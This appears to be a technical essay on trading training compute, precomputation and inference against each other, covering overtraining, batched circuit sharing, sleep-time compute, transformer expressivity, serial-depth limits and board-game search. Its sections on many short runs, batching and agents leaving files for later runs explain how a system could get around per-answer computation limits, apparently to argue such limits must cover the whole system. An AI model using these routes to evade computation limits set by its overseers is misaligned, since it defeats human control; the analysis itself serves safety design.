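The break-even formula also applies here. Over 2 trillion tokens, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP of inference, so the extra training must take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Each token saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the savings match the extra training compute after roughly 600 billion tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) compares one-off extra training with a saving on every token in the same way, and requires the two models to be equally good in use.

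Developers call this *overtraining*, although the model keeps improving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives ratios of one or two tokens per weight for the early models GPT-3 and Gopher, compared with about 1,900 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Lee and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen2 model, with half a billion weights, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That is 24,000 tokens per weight, 1,200 times the Chinchilla ratio.

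Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion weights, to see whether such long training still helps. The loss of the smallest model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per weight, but each further improvement took far more data than the last. A formula fitted only to ordinary training runs overestimated the gains. Lee and colleagues add that the supply of useful text limits how far developers can extend training.

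A running limit measured in FLOP gives developers another reason to overtrain. Under a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, a model with 10 billion weights can generate 50,000 tokens, ten times as many as a model with 100 billion. The smaller model can use the extra tokens for a longer chain of thought or several attempts at the same question.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) study nearly this situation in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They set one cap on training compute and another on inference compute, then look for the best combination of model size, number of training tokens and number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A smaller model usually has a lower p but can make more attempts within the inference cap.

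They fitted their formulas to 106 versions of models with 5 million to 901 million weights. Both of their methods lead to much smaller models and much longer training than the Chinchilla rule does. In one comparison, every model had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token position in its answer, summed over all attempts. A model with 37 million weights could make 27 attempts, and one with 455 million could make two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small overtrained model succeeded on 49.9% of the questions, and the best model trained by the Chinchilla rule succeeded on 27.3%.

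The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, but on one of them both models failed almost completely, scoring 0.14% and 0.07%. The advantage remained after further training on specific tasks, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower. The largest model in the study has fewer than a billion weights, and the forecasts for large training runs are extrapolations. The scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right. In practice, someone has to recognize the right attempt, and the inference budget does not include that work, so the results are most relevant to tasks where answers are easy to check, such as guessing a password.

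### Answering many questions at once

So far, each answer has had its own number of running steps, T. But a system that receives many questions together can sometimes share work among them, even if it has prepared nothing in advance. According to a theorem Uhlig published in 1974, such sharing is possible for every Boolean function that needs a circuit of nearly the maximum size.

Shannon showed by a counting argument that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. Uhlig proved that a single circuit of almost the same size can compute such a function on two unrelated inputs. *Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (Kretschmer, 2022) summarizes the proof.

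We split the function f according to the first bit of the question. Let f₀ be the function of the remaining bits when the first bit is 0, and f₁ the function when it is 1. We then build three circuits, each for a function of n − 1 bits:

- A computes f₀.
- B computes f₀ XOR f₁, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.
- C computes f₁.

There are two ways to get each half of f. We can compute f₀ as A or as B XOR C, and f₁ as C or as A XOR B. If we put the two questions in numerical order, no circuit ever has to work on both:

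| First bits of the two questions | Circuits for the first answer | Circuits for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | A | B XOR C |
| 0 and 1 | A | C |
| 1 and 1 | A XOR B | C |

Each of the three circuits is about half the size of a full circuit for f, so the total is about 1.5 full circuits instead of two. If we split on the first ten bits, we need 1,025 small circuits, each about 1/1,024 of the full size. When n is large, the total is about 0.1% more than one full circuit, plus a little wiring to send each question to the right places.

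We can apply the same method to the small circuits to answer four questions at once, then eight, and so on. The number of questions can grow faster than any fixed power of n, for example as 2^√n, while the extra circuitry is still a vanishing fraction of the total. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) describes the additional copies as computed "for free".

Suppose a rule allows a system to use an average of 1% of a full circuit's gates per question. The system could not answer a question asked alone, but it could answer 200 together with one shared computation, using an average of about 0.5% for each. A running limit therefore has to apply to the whole computation that produces an answer, even if other answers share it, because a limit on the average over a batch would allow much longer computations.

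The theorem has a narrow scope, however. The circuits it concerns are too large to build unless n is small, and it guarantees no saving for a function that already has a small circuit. For other resources, such as the number of bits two people must exchange to solve a problem, *direct-sum theorems* show that the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of times the task is repeated.

Sharing computation can help with ordinary functions too. Kretschmer gives the example of multiplying a fixed n-by-n matrix by a list of n bits, which takes nearly n² gates for most matrices. Handling n lists separately would take about n³ gates, but handling them together is matrix multiplication, which takes fewer than n^2.38 gates, up to a constant factor. We therefore can't assume, without a separate proof, that producing a thousand dangerous plans takes a thousand times as much computation as producing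 one.

### Preparation after deployment

A developer can fix a model's weights and still let the surrounding system accumulate results. The system might write notes for later use, cache earlier computations, or search a library of documents. If it can search the internet, its store includes the results of other people's computations, so adding up the sizes of the developer's files doesn't measure that store.

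Some systems deliberately use idle time to prepare for questions. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) divides each problem into a context, available early, and a question, which arrives later. Before the question arrives, a model reads the context, tries to predict what people will ask, and writes down useful inferences. Once the question arrives, the model uses these notes to answer it.

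One of the contexts describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before it sees the question, a model can work out from the context that Bob can force a win when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. When the question arrives, the model only has to count the stack sizes that fit this rule, which gives 809. Most of the reasoning happens before the running limit applies.

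In tests on mathematics problems, this preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens generated after the question. With ten questions about each context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. That calculation prices a token generated after the question at ten times a token generated beforehand, because fast answers are more expensive to provide. If preparation takes 10,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200, it saves money from the second question at that price, but it reduces the total number of tokens only from the thirteenth. The reported saving is therefore in money, and total computation may fall by less, or not at all.

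Preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict from the context. Lin and colleagues found this by sorting the problems into five groups according to the probability that another language model gave to the question after reading the context. The result fits the theory of fresh instances, since notes help only with the parts of a question that someone could anticipate. The notes helped most when the model had few tokens for its answer. When it had plenty, they sometimes made its answers slightly worse, perhaps because they contained distracting material.

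*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the technique as a way to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The technique produces notes in ordinary language, so a person could inspect them. Lee and colleagues use a different kind of "sleep", whose results people can't easily read. A transformer keeps a cache of numbers for the text it has processed. In their models, after a fixed number of tokens, the network passes over the latest stretch of text again and refines the part of the cache for that stretch. It then generates new tokens at the normal speed.

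On unfamiliar computer code, models with one extra pass predicted the next token as well as ordinary models given more than twice as much preceding text. Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 1.2 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A limit on computation per generated token would not apply to the extra passes, but a limit on all computation between question and answer would, except for passes over text that the system received before the question.

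### Many short runs make one long run

A program can also get around a limit on running steps directly if its memory lasts from one run to the next. Suppose the program needs kT steps, but the limit allows only T per run.

1. Run the program for T steps, then save the contents of its memory and the position it has reached.
2. Start a new run, load what the last run saved, and continue for another T steps.
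3. Repeat until there have been k runs.

The program has now taken kT steps, although no single run exceeded the limit. If saving and loading use c steps per run, the program makes k(T − c) steps of progress. When the runs share a memory that they can read and write in place, c can be small, because each run needs to load only the part it is working on.

For example, a limit of 10⁹ steps would almost always stop a search through 10¹² keys before it found the right one. But a thousand runs can cover every key if each searches a different block of 10⁹. Each run only has to pass on the number of the next block, which fits in ten bits. If someone assigns the blocks in advance, the runs need no shared memory and can take place at the same time.

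Shared memory matters more when each step depends on the one before. A thousand separate runs do a thousand times as much work as one, but none contains more than T consecutive steps. If each run can continue from where the last one stopped, the thousand runs together can carry out a chain of nearly 1,000T steps. A bound on what shallow circuits can compute might therefore apply to a single run but not to the whole series.

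The guarantees in the previous section can still apply to k runs if we replace T with kT. In the example of inverting a random permutation, the bound by Coretti and colleagues limited the chance of success to about five in a trillion for one run. The bound rises to about five in a million if a system makes a million runs at the same target, and to about 0.5% after a billion. The guarantee is useful only if someone also limits the number of runs.

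Erasing the system's memory after each answer stops a computation from continuing across questions only if nothing else carries the results forward. A user can paste one answer into the next question, and a program can do the same automatically. An agent that can write files, send messages or edit a web page can leave results where a later run will find them. In these cases, the limit must cover the combined system, including the people or programs that pass answers along.

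### Does amortization make precomputation free?

If enough people use the same precomputation, each person's share of the work becomes small. Bernstein and Lange use the term "amortization-eliminates-precomputation fallacy" for the argument that precomputation can therefore be ignored and only the work done at run time matters.

In their attack on elliptic-curve keys, 2¹⁷⁰ steps of preparation reduce the running steps to about 2⁸⁵ per key. If an attacker uses this preparation against 2⁴⁰ keys, or about a trillion, the running steps total about 2¹²⁵, but each key's share of the preparation is still 2¹³⁰ steps. That is four times the 2¹²⁸ steps that the standard attack takes per key without preparation. By the break-even formula, the attacker would need about 2⁴² keys before the preparation saved steps overall.

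Even this is too generous, because it assumes that an attacker without preparation would treat each key separately. Bernstein and Lange cite a method by Kuhn and Struik that reuses results from earlier keys, which divides the average number of steps per key by √Q when there are Q keys. With 2⁴⁰ keys, the average is about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far below 2¹³⁰. D in the break-even formula should therefore be the average number of steps per question for the best method that answers all the questions without separate preparation.

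The argument still fails with more targets. Even spread over 2⁸⁰ keys, the preparation would take 2⁹⁰ steps per key, 32 times the 2⁸⁵ steps needed to run the attack. Bernstein and Lange find it much easier to imagine attackers becoming able to do 2⁸⁵ steps than 2⁸⁰ real targets existing.

The amount of computation that preparation adds per question therefore depends on P and on how many questions are actually asked. For the language model in the earlier example, the training computation per answer falls to the amount needed to produce an answer after 30 billion answers. A popular service can reach that number, so dividing by Q describes the developer's use of computation reasonably well in this case.

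But the developer must still complete all 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training before the model gives its first answer. A group with only a thousandth of this compute cannot train the model, however many questions it expects to answer later. Someone who obtains a copy of the finished weights can use the results of the whole computation without performing any of it, even to answer a single question.

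## Trained weights compared with an advice string

A file of model weights has the main features of an advice string. The developer fixes it before any question arrives, the model uses the same file for every question, and a limit on running steps does not count the work of producing it. The closer the likeness, the more we can use theorems about advice to determine what a trained model can do in a limited number of steps.

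Adding weights to a model usually increases the computation needed to run it. A program that looks up a chess position reads only a few entries in its table, but most transformers use every weight for every token, at two FLOP per weight. Under a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP, such a model can therefore have at most 5 × 10¹¹ weights if it needs 1,000 tokens per answer. *Mixture-of-experts* models can have more weights under the same limit because they use only some of them for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has about 26 billion weights and uses about 4 billion per token.

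### Answering in one pass

When a transformer answers in one pass, without first writing a chain of thought, its layers process all the tokens of the question in parallel, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the question's length. Theorists therefore compare it with circuits of polynomial size and constant depth. The class *AC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. The class *TC⁰* also allows *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate can determine whether most of its inputs are 1, which no AC⁰ circuit family can do for every input length.

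*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a *log-precision* transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Log precision means that each number in the network has at most a constant multiple of log n bits when the question has n tokens. The proof turns the transformer into a circuit.

1. Most operations in a layer combine only a few numbers, so their input is at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c. There are only nᶜ possible inputs, and a circuit of depth three can hold a table of all the results. For 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million entries.
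2. *Attention*, the operation that brings together information from different tokens, has to add up n numbers. Threshold circuits can do this at a fixed depth, say a.
3. Each layer then takes 9 + 2a levels of gates, and a transformer with L layers takes 3 + (9 + 2a)L. This depth does not depend on n.

Step 1 works for any function of that few bits, so it holds whatever weights training produces. A version of the theorem also covers models with different weights for each question length, although the circuits are then nonuniform. For one fixed set of weights, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program with very little memory can generate the circuits. This limits the transformer to *uniform* TC⁰, which contains no undecidable problems.

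Log precision describes current systems reasonably well, because many models use 16-bit numbers and log₂ n is 16 when n is 65,536 tokens. The limit is tighter if precision stays constant as questions get longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-pass transformer can then solve only problems in AC⁰, even with different weights for each input length.

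Merrill and Sabharwal also define an *advice transformer*, which receives an advice string along with the question. If the string describes a threshold circuit, the transformer can evaluate each level of the circuit with two layers. The first layer copies to each wire the value of the gate or input it comes from. The second averages the values on each gate's wires and compares the result with the gate's threshold. A transformer with 2d layers can therefore evaluate any circuit of depth d, and advice transformers with polynomially long advice can solve every problem in nonuniform TC⁰, including the halting problem in unary notation.

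The advice here is part of the input, like a manual that a developer puts before every question. Merrill and Sabharwal set the weights of their transformer by hand, so their theorem does not show that training would produce them.

### Adding written steps

A chain of thought lets a transformer read its own output and continue from there. Li and colleagues prove that with polynomially many written steps, transformers of fixed depth and constant precision can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, provided their weights can change with the length of the question.

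Their proof stores a circuit in the model's *position embeddings*, lists of numbers that mark each token's place in the text. In some models, training sets these numbers along with the other weights. An example circuit is (NOT x₁) AND x₂, with x₁ at position 1 and x₂ at position 2.

1. The embedding at position 2 contains the instruction "NOT, 1". The transformer fetches x₁, reverses it and writes the result at position 3.
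2. The embedding at position 3 contains "AND, 2, 3". The transformer fetches the bits at those two positions and writes the answer at position 4.

Simulating a circuit with T gates takes about T written steps. The position embeddings work exactly like an advice string, because they describe a different circuit for each question length, and the step count excludes the work of finding that circuit. A person reading the chain of thought would see only a row of 0s and 1s, because the procedure that produces them is in the weights.

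Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, with one set of weights for all input lengths, polynomially many steps give exactly P, the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. They assume log precision, an idealized form of attention and small changes to the standard design. Li and colleagues also get P if a program has to generate the weights for each length. The difference between P and P/poly therefore comes from letting the weights change with length without requiring a program to generate them.

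The table lists the main results. The number of layers is constant in every row.

| Written steps | Bits per number | New weights for each length? | Problems the transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Constant | Yes | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | About log n | No | Only problems in uniform TC⁰ |
| Polynomial in n | Constant | Yes | Exactly P/poly |
| Polynomial in n | About log n | No | Exactly P |

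The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) describes the same situation for a constant number of layers and uniform circuits. It adds that a transformer that writes about n steps can solve only problems solvable in about n² steps, and that one that writes an unlimited number can simulate any program. Some of these results, including the one for P, use an attention rule that averages the best-matching positions, whereas real models use softmax, a smoother rule. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider connecting such results with the behavior of real trained models a central challenge.

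### What a limit on reasoning tokens guarantees

A limit on reasoning tokens restricts a model's *serial depth*, the number of dependent operations it can perform in sequence. A model with 100 layers that writes 5,000 tokens can apply at most about 500,000 layers in succession. Training changes the weights but not the number of layers, so this restriction holds however the model is trained.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' depth measure that evaluators can calculate before training from the model's architecture, training recipe and planned deployment. Ordinary prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning do not change its value.

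A new architecture can greatly change a model's serial depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B at a text length of 256,000 tokens. DiffusionGemma, a related model, revises a block of text repeatedly before finishing it. Its upper bound is 608,016 if people cannot interpret the intermediate versions, and 23,571 if they can. A limit on finished tokens would not count these revisions. Mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than models that use all their weights, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

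Limiting serial depth makes a system safer only if dangerous tasks need a lot of it, and most of the evidence that any task does is conjectural. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but it is still open whether TC⁰ is smaller than P. The evidence falls into three groups:

- **Proved for all weights.** At constant precision, one-pass transformers cannot compute parity or majority on sufficiently long inputs.
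- **Proved for one set of weights serving all lengths.** At log precision, one-pass transformers cannot solve planning problems in their most general form, where the shortest plan can be exponentially long. This follows from a theorem that programs with more memory can solve more problems.
- **Conjectured.** At log precision, one-pass transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations or satisfiability, or multiply long lists of permutations of five objects. The first claim needs TC⁰ to differ from P, the second needs it to differ from NP, and the third needs it to differ from a class called NC¹.

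The results that hold for all weights apply however much precomputation produced them, but they rule out almost nothing for models of realistic size. In Håstad's bound for parity, for example, the exponent grows with n^(1/(d−1)), which is only 1.15 for n = 1,000,000 bits and depth d = 100. The circuit for a 100-layer transformer would be at least that deep, so the bound rules out nothing for such a model.

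Width can also replace some written steps. If a chain of thought has 20 tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are about a million possible chains. A wide circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. This is why the table gives the same limit for about log n steps as for none. For longer chains, Li and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that wide models can solve problems that narrow ones cannot, whatever fixed power of n limits the number of steps. They count functions, as Shannon did, to show that some simple formulas have so many clauses that no circuit the size of the narrow model's whole computation can evaluate them, while a wide model can do so in one pass. A token limit therefore also needs a limit on the computation per token.

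Running many short chains is less effective than widening the model. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle with two separate paths, in which a model must find which of two endpoints is connected to a given starting point. The labels and the order of the connections are random, so no one can store the answer in advance. The paper treats each written step as looking up one point's neighbors. When the paths have length 100, a procedure that makes 99 lookups always solves the puzzle, but one that makes only 49 is right exactly half the time. Taking a majority vote over many independent attempts with 49 lookups does not improve that rate.

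That theorem concerns the simplified lookup procedure. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a similar result about constant-length chains in transformers themselves, assuming that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory is outside TC⁰.

Experiments with small models also suggest that written steps are hard to replace. Li and colleagues trained transformers to multiply permutations of five objects. Some learned to write out the partial products and read them back. Others were trained to predict the same partial products but could not use them as written steps. Both groups therefore got the same extra information, but the models without written steps mostly scored around 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one number out of five.

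Such failures do not rule out weights that would succeed. In another of their tasks, a model must repeatedly square a number and take the remainder after dividing by a prime, with both numbers below 1,000. This was difficult for the trained transformers without a chain of thought. But there are only 168 primes below 1,000, so a table of every answer for up to 100 squarings would take about 21 megabytes, which a larger model could in principle store.

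### How much the weights can hold

A weight file can hold no more information than its size in bits. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 10¹² weights takes up two terabytes. Measurements of how much models memorize give lower figures.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after seeing it 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, 10¹² weights hold 250 gigabytes.

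In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to write down the strings with a model's help than without it. As they enlarged the dataset, this difference rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity. That capacity was about 3.5 bits per weight with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. At their overall estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, 10¹² weights would hold 450 gigabytes.

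*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per weight, for small transformers that memorized random labels. At that rate, 10¹² weights would hold about 100 gigabytes. The figures probably differ because the studies used different models, data and training methods. None of the studies measured a model with close to 10¹² weights, so these totals are extrapolations.

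Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier work underestimated transformers because it trained them too briefly and with poorly chosen settings. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could perfectly learn a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with each fact appearing up to 40,000 times. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of facts.

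The slow growth applies to the part of the network outside the vocabulary table. That table has a row of weights for every name in the vocabulary, and in these experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. If each random fact has n possible answers, N facts contain N log₂ n bits, and the weight file must be large enough to hold them all.

To hold for every training run, an upper limit on what the weights store must still be based on file size, because a better training method could raise the measured capacity. The measured figures are more useful for judging what current models contain.

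A complete table of answers would fit in 250 gigabytes only if the questions were very short. At one bit per answer, that is enough space for every yes-or-no question of 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text. The complete seven-piece chess table is more than 70 times too large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 10¹² weights to memorize all the facts in the public database Wikidata, if it saw each fact 100 times.

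Training data also contain far more than the weights can hold. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens. To predict text well, it has to find patterns that many passages share. In smaller models, Morris and colleagues observed that when the dataset became larger than the model's capacity, the models memorized less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns.

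A pattern can be a procedure, like long multiplication, or a connection between facts. Basareh and colleagues found that models needed less capacity when some facts followed from others, for example when a relation held in both directions.

An evaluator often can't tell from a single answer whether a model memorized it or worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later gives the right number may have remembered the passage or done the arithmetic. New questions, such as powers unlikely to appear in the training data, make the two easier to distinguish.

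### Where weights differ from free advice

An advice string only has to exist, even if nobody knows how to find it. Theorems showing that useful advice exists therefore do not transfer easily to trained models, because training might never find weights that encode such advice.

Training is a program that starts from data and random numbers and runs for a limited time. It cannot reliably produce the right advice for the halting problem at every input length. It could run many short programs and record which ones halt, but a program still running after 10²⁴ steps might halt later. The limit on training time also rules out some advice that is computable but takes a very large amount of computation to produce, such as the tables for Bernstein and Lange's attack on P-256.

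Weights are also approximate. Advice for a problem in P/poly has to give the right answer to every question of its length, while training reduces the average error on a set of examples. Questions that resemble few of the examples have little influence on the weights, and the model may get them wrong. Weights are therefore a less reliable store than a tablebase. Approximation also weakens the theorems as safety guarantees, because a transformer that cannot solve every planning problem might still solve 99% of those that people care about. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, their limits concern exact solutions, although some extend to approximate ones. A theorem that limits accuracy, such as the one by He and colleagues for long products, gives a stronger guarantee.

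A trained model also uses the same weights for questions of every length, whereas an advice string can change with each length. Li and colleagues note that when training sets each position's embedding separately, a model cannot learn the right values for positions beyond those in its training data. A procedure stored in those embeddings would stop working on questions longer than the ones in training.

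This difference is small, however, for a deployed model with a maximum input length. Suppose that each length n needs its own advice of n² bits. The strings for lengths 1 to 1,000 take about 3.3 × 10⁸ bits in total, or 42 megabytes. A large model could hold them all and choose the right one for each question.

### Computation recorded in the data

Weights also depend on data, which contain the results of work that people and machines have done. By the usual rule, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, whether the token is a random digit or comes from a proof that took years to find. Training compute therefore includes the work of learning from the text but not the work of producing it.

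Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some transformers on shortest paths that a program had already found through randomly labeled graphs. One such path is a list of ten points. The list leaves out the search that ruled out the other routes, and so does the FLOP count for training. They also trained models on lists of all the points that a search had visited, in order. Those lists show more of the program's work, but the program still did that work before training began.

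The omitted amount can be much larger than the training compute. Suppose a model with 10¹² weights makes 100 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, using about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer then keeps the one correct answer, shortens it to 500 tokens and uses it to train a model with 10¹⁰ weights. One pass over this text takes 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 67,000 times less than producing it. This makes distillation useful to a developer with little compute of its own.

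People's work is harder to measure. An organic chemistry textbook contains reactions that generations of chemists found by trial and error, along with warnings about the ones that failed. A one-line correction to a program may have taken a programmer a week to find. No one can convincingly convert this work into FLOP, but a model that learns from it can avoid many of the same mistakes.

Experiments add information that computation alone may not provide. A clinical trial can follow thousands of patients for years to produce a sentence about whether a drug works, and no known simulation could replace the trial. That sentence serves as advice to a model trained on it, because it supplies a fact the model could not have computed in any realistic number of steps, during training or afterwards.

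The limit on what training can find therefore depends on the data as well as on the compute used in training. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP cannot by itself produce results that need 10³⁰ FLOP, but it can learn them if someone else has already computed them and published a short enough summary. Readers may not be able to tell from the summary how much computation it took. For example, a pair of large prime factors can be checked with one multiplication, however much computation was needed to find them.

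Data are a much weaker source of advice than the theory allows. People and machines have done only a finite amount of work, they have recorded only part of it, and many of the records repeat each other. A model may also fail to retain a result that appears only a few times in its training data. But the supply grows whenever someone publishes a proof, an experiment or a model's output. Two training runs ten years apart could therefore produce systems with very different stores of results, even with the same number of FLOP, the same architecture and the same limit on running steps.

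## Measured exchanges between training and inference

The first clean measurements of how much running time training can replace came from board games. In a game-playing program, we can keep the weights fixed, change the amount of search per move and measure how well it plays. Language models are harder to measure because developers usually change the model, its data and its use of running time together.

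### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It won all 100 games against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A *tree search* then runs the network on many positions further ahead. Training moves the results of this search into the weights:

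1. In each position, the program runs a search that calls the network about 1,600 times. The search returns most often to the moves that keep looking good, so its visit counts are a better guide than the network's first estimate.
2. The program picks a move using these counts and plays on until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that a single pass through the network comes closer to the search's counts and to the actual result of the game.
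4. The next search starts from a better network and produces better examples.

This is distillation with an unusual teacher. The student is the network alone, and the teacher is the same network combined with search.

The *Elo* system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its preferred move after one pass, was rated 3,055. At that difference, the system predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000.

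Even so, the network alone came within 90 rating points of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using a large search. A single pass through the 2017 network therefore gave nearly the same playing strength as a full search had two years earlier. But two ratings for one network aren't enough to calculate an exchange rate between training and search, which requires varying the two separately.

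### An exchange rate for Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures the exchange between training and inference in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale.

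On the 9×9 board, snapshots from different stages of training searched between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a player needed about a fifteenth of the running compute to reach the same rating. This trade-off held even when the program searched a single position, the minimum. At this rate, cutting the computation per move by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training compute.

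*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of these data, notes that the search during training always covered 64 positions. Any difference between two results for the same snapshot therefore comes from search during play. The paper reports that one of the networks uses about 4.1 million FLOP per position, so a limit of 10 million FLOP per move would allow that player to search only two positions.

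Jones had expected running compute to be much less valuable than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI. They used the same rule for choosing network size throughout, to isolate the effect of search, and found that the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training depends on how well the program already plays. Weak programs needed slightly more than 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. For strong programs, 40 times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of only about 13.

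The exchange disappeared near perfect play. Beyond about −500 Elo, a rating at which a player would score about 5% against a perfect opponent, larger models were not enough, and further improvement required more search. A tight limit on search therefore did hold back play on Hex, at least for Jones's small networks, the largest of which had eight layers of 1,024 units.

The compute needed for training also depends on the size of the problem. Jones found that each step up in board size multiplied the training compute required for perfect play by about seven. If that continued, a 13×13 board would take 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board, and a 19×19 board about 280 million times as much.

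It isn't clear that these rules hold for larger games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar curves to programs that play Connect Four and Pentago. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are much smaller than the best size given by the curve. Either the curve doesn't apply to Go and chess, or those programs would have played better with networks up to a hundred times larger and the same training time. According to the paper, smaller networks have an advantage when each move has a time limit.

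### Chess from a network that does not search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a transformer to reproduce the results of a strong chess search program without doing any search itself. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

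The researchers then trained transformers to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't look at the opponent's replies. The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

The table shows results from a tournament between programs and from 10,000 puzzles in which a program had to find the whole winning sequence. "Value network" means that the program evaluates only the positions one move ahead.

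| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

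Memorized positions can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network had learned something that works on new positions. But it was 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Search added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela Chess Zero.

The network that earned a grandmaster rating against people on Lichess was rated only 2299 there against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the rating was lower because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely and play on in lost games that people would resign, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning, because many moves looked equally good. When the network and Stockfish both rated all of the network's top five moves as more than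 99% certain to win, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. Its play therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already won.

Playing without search doesn't necessarily take less computation. Each input is 79 tokens long, so one pass through the transformer takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Evaluating about 30 legal moves in separate passes takes about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP. Stockfish spends about 1.5 seconds evaluating the same moves, which is at most about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations if a processor core does between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ operations per second. The transformer may well do more arithmetic per move than the search it imitates, and Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical.

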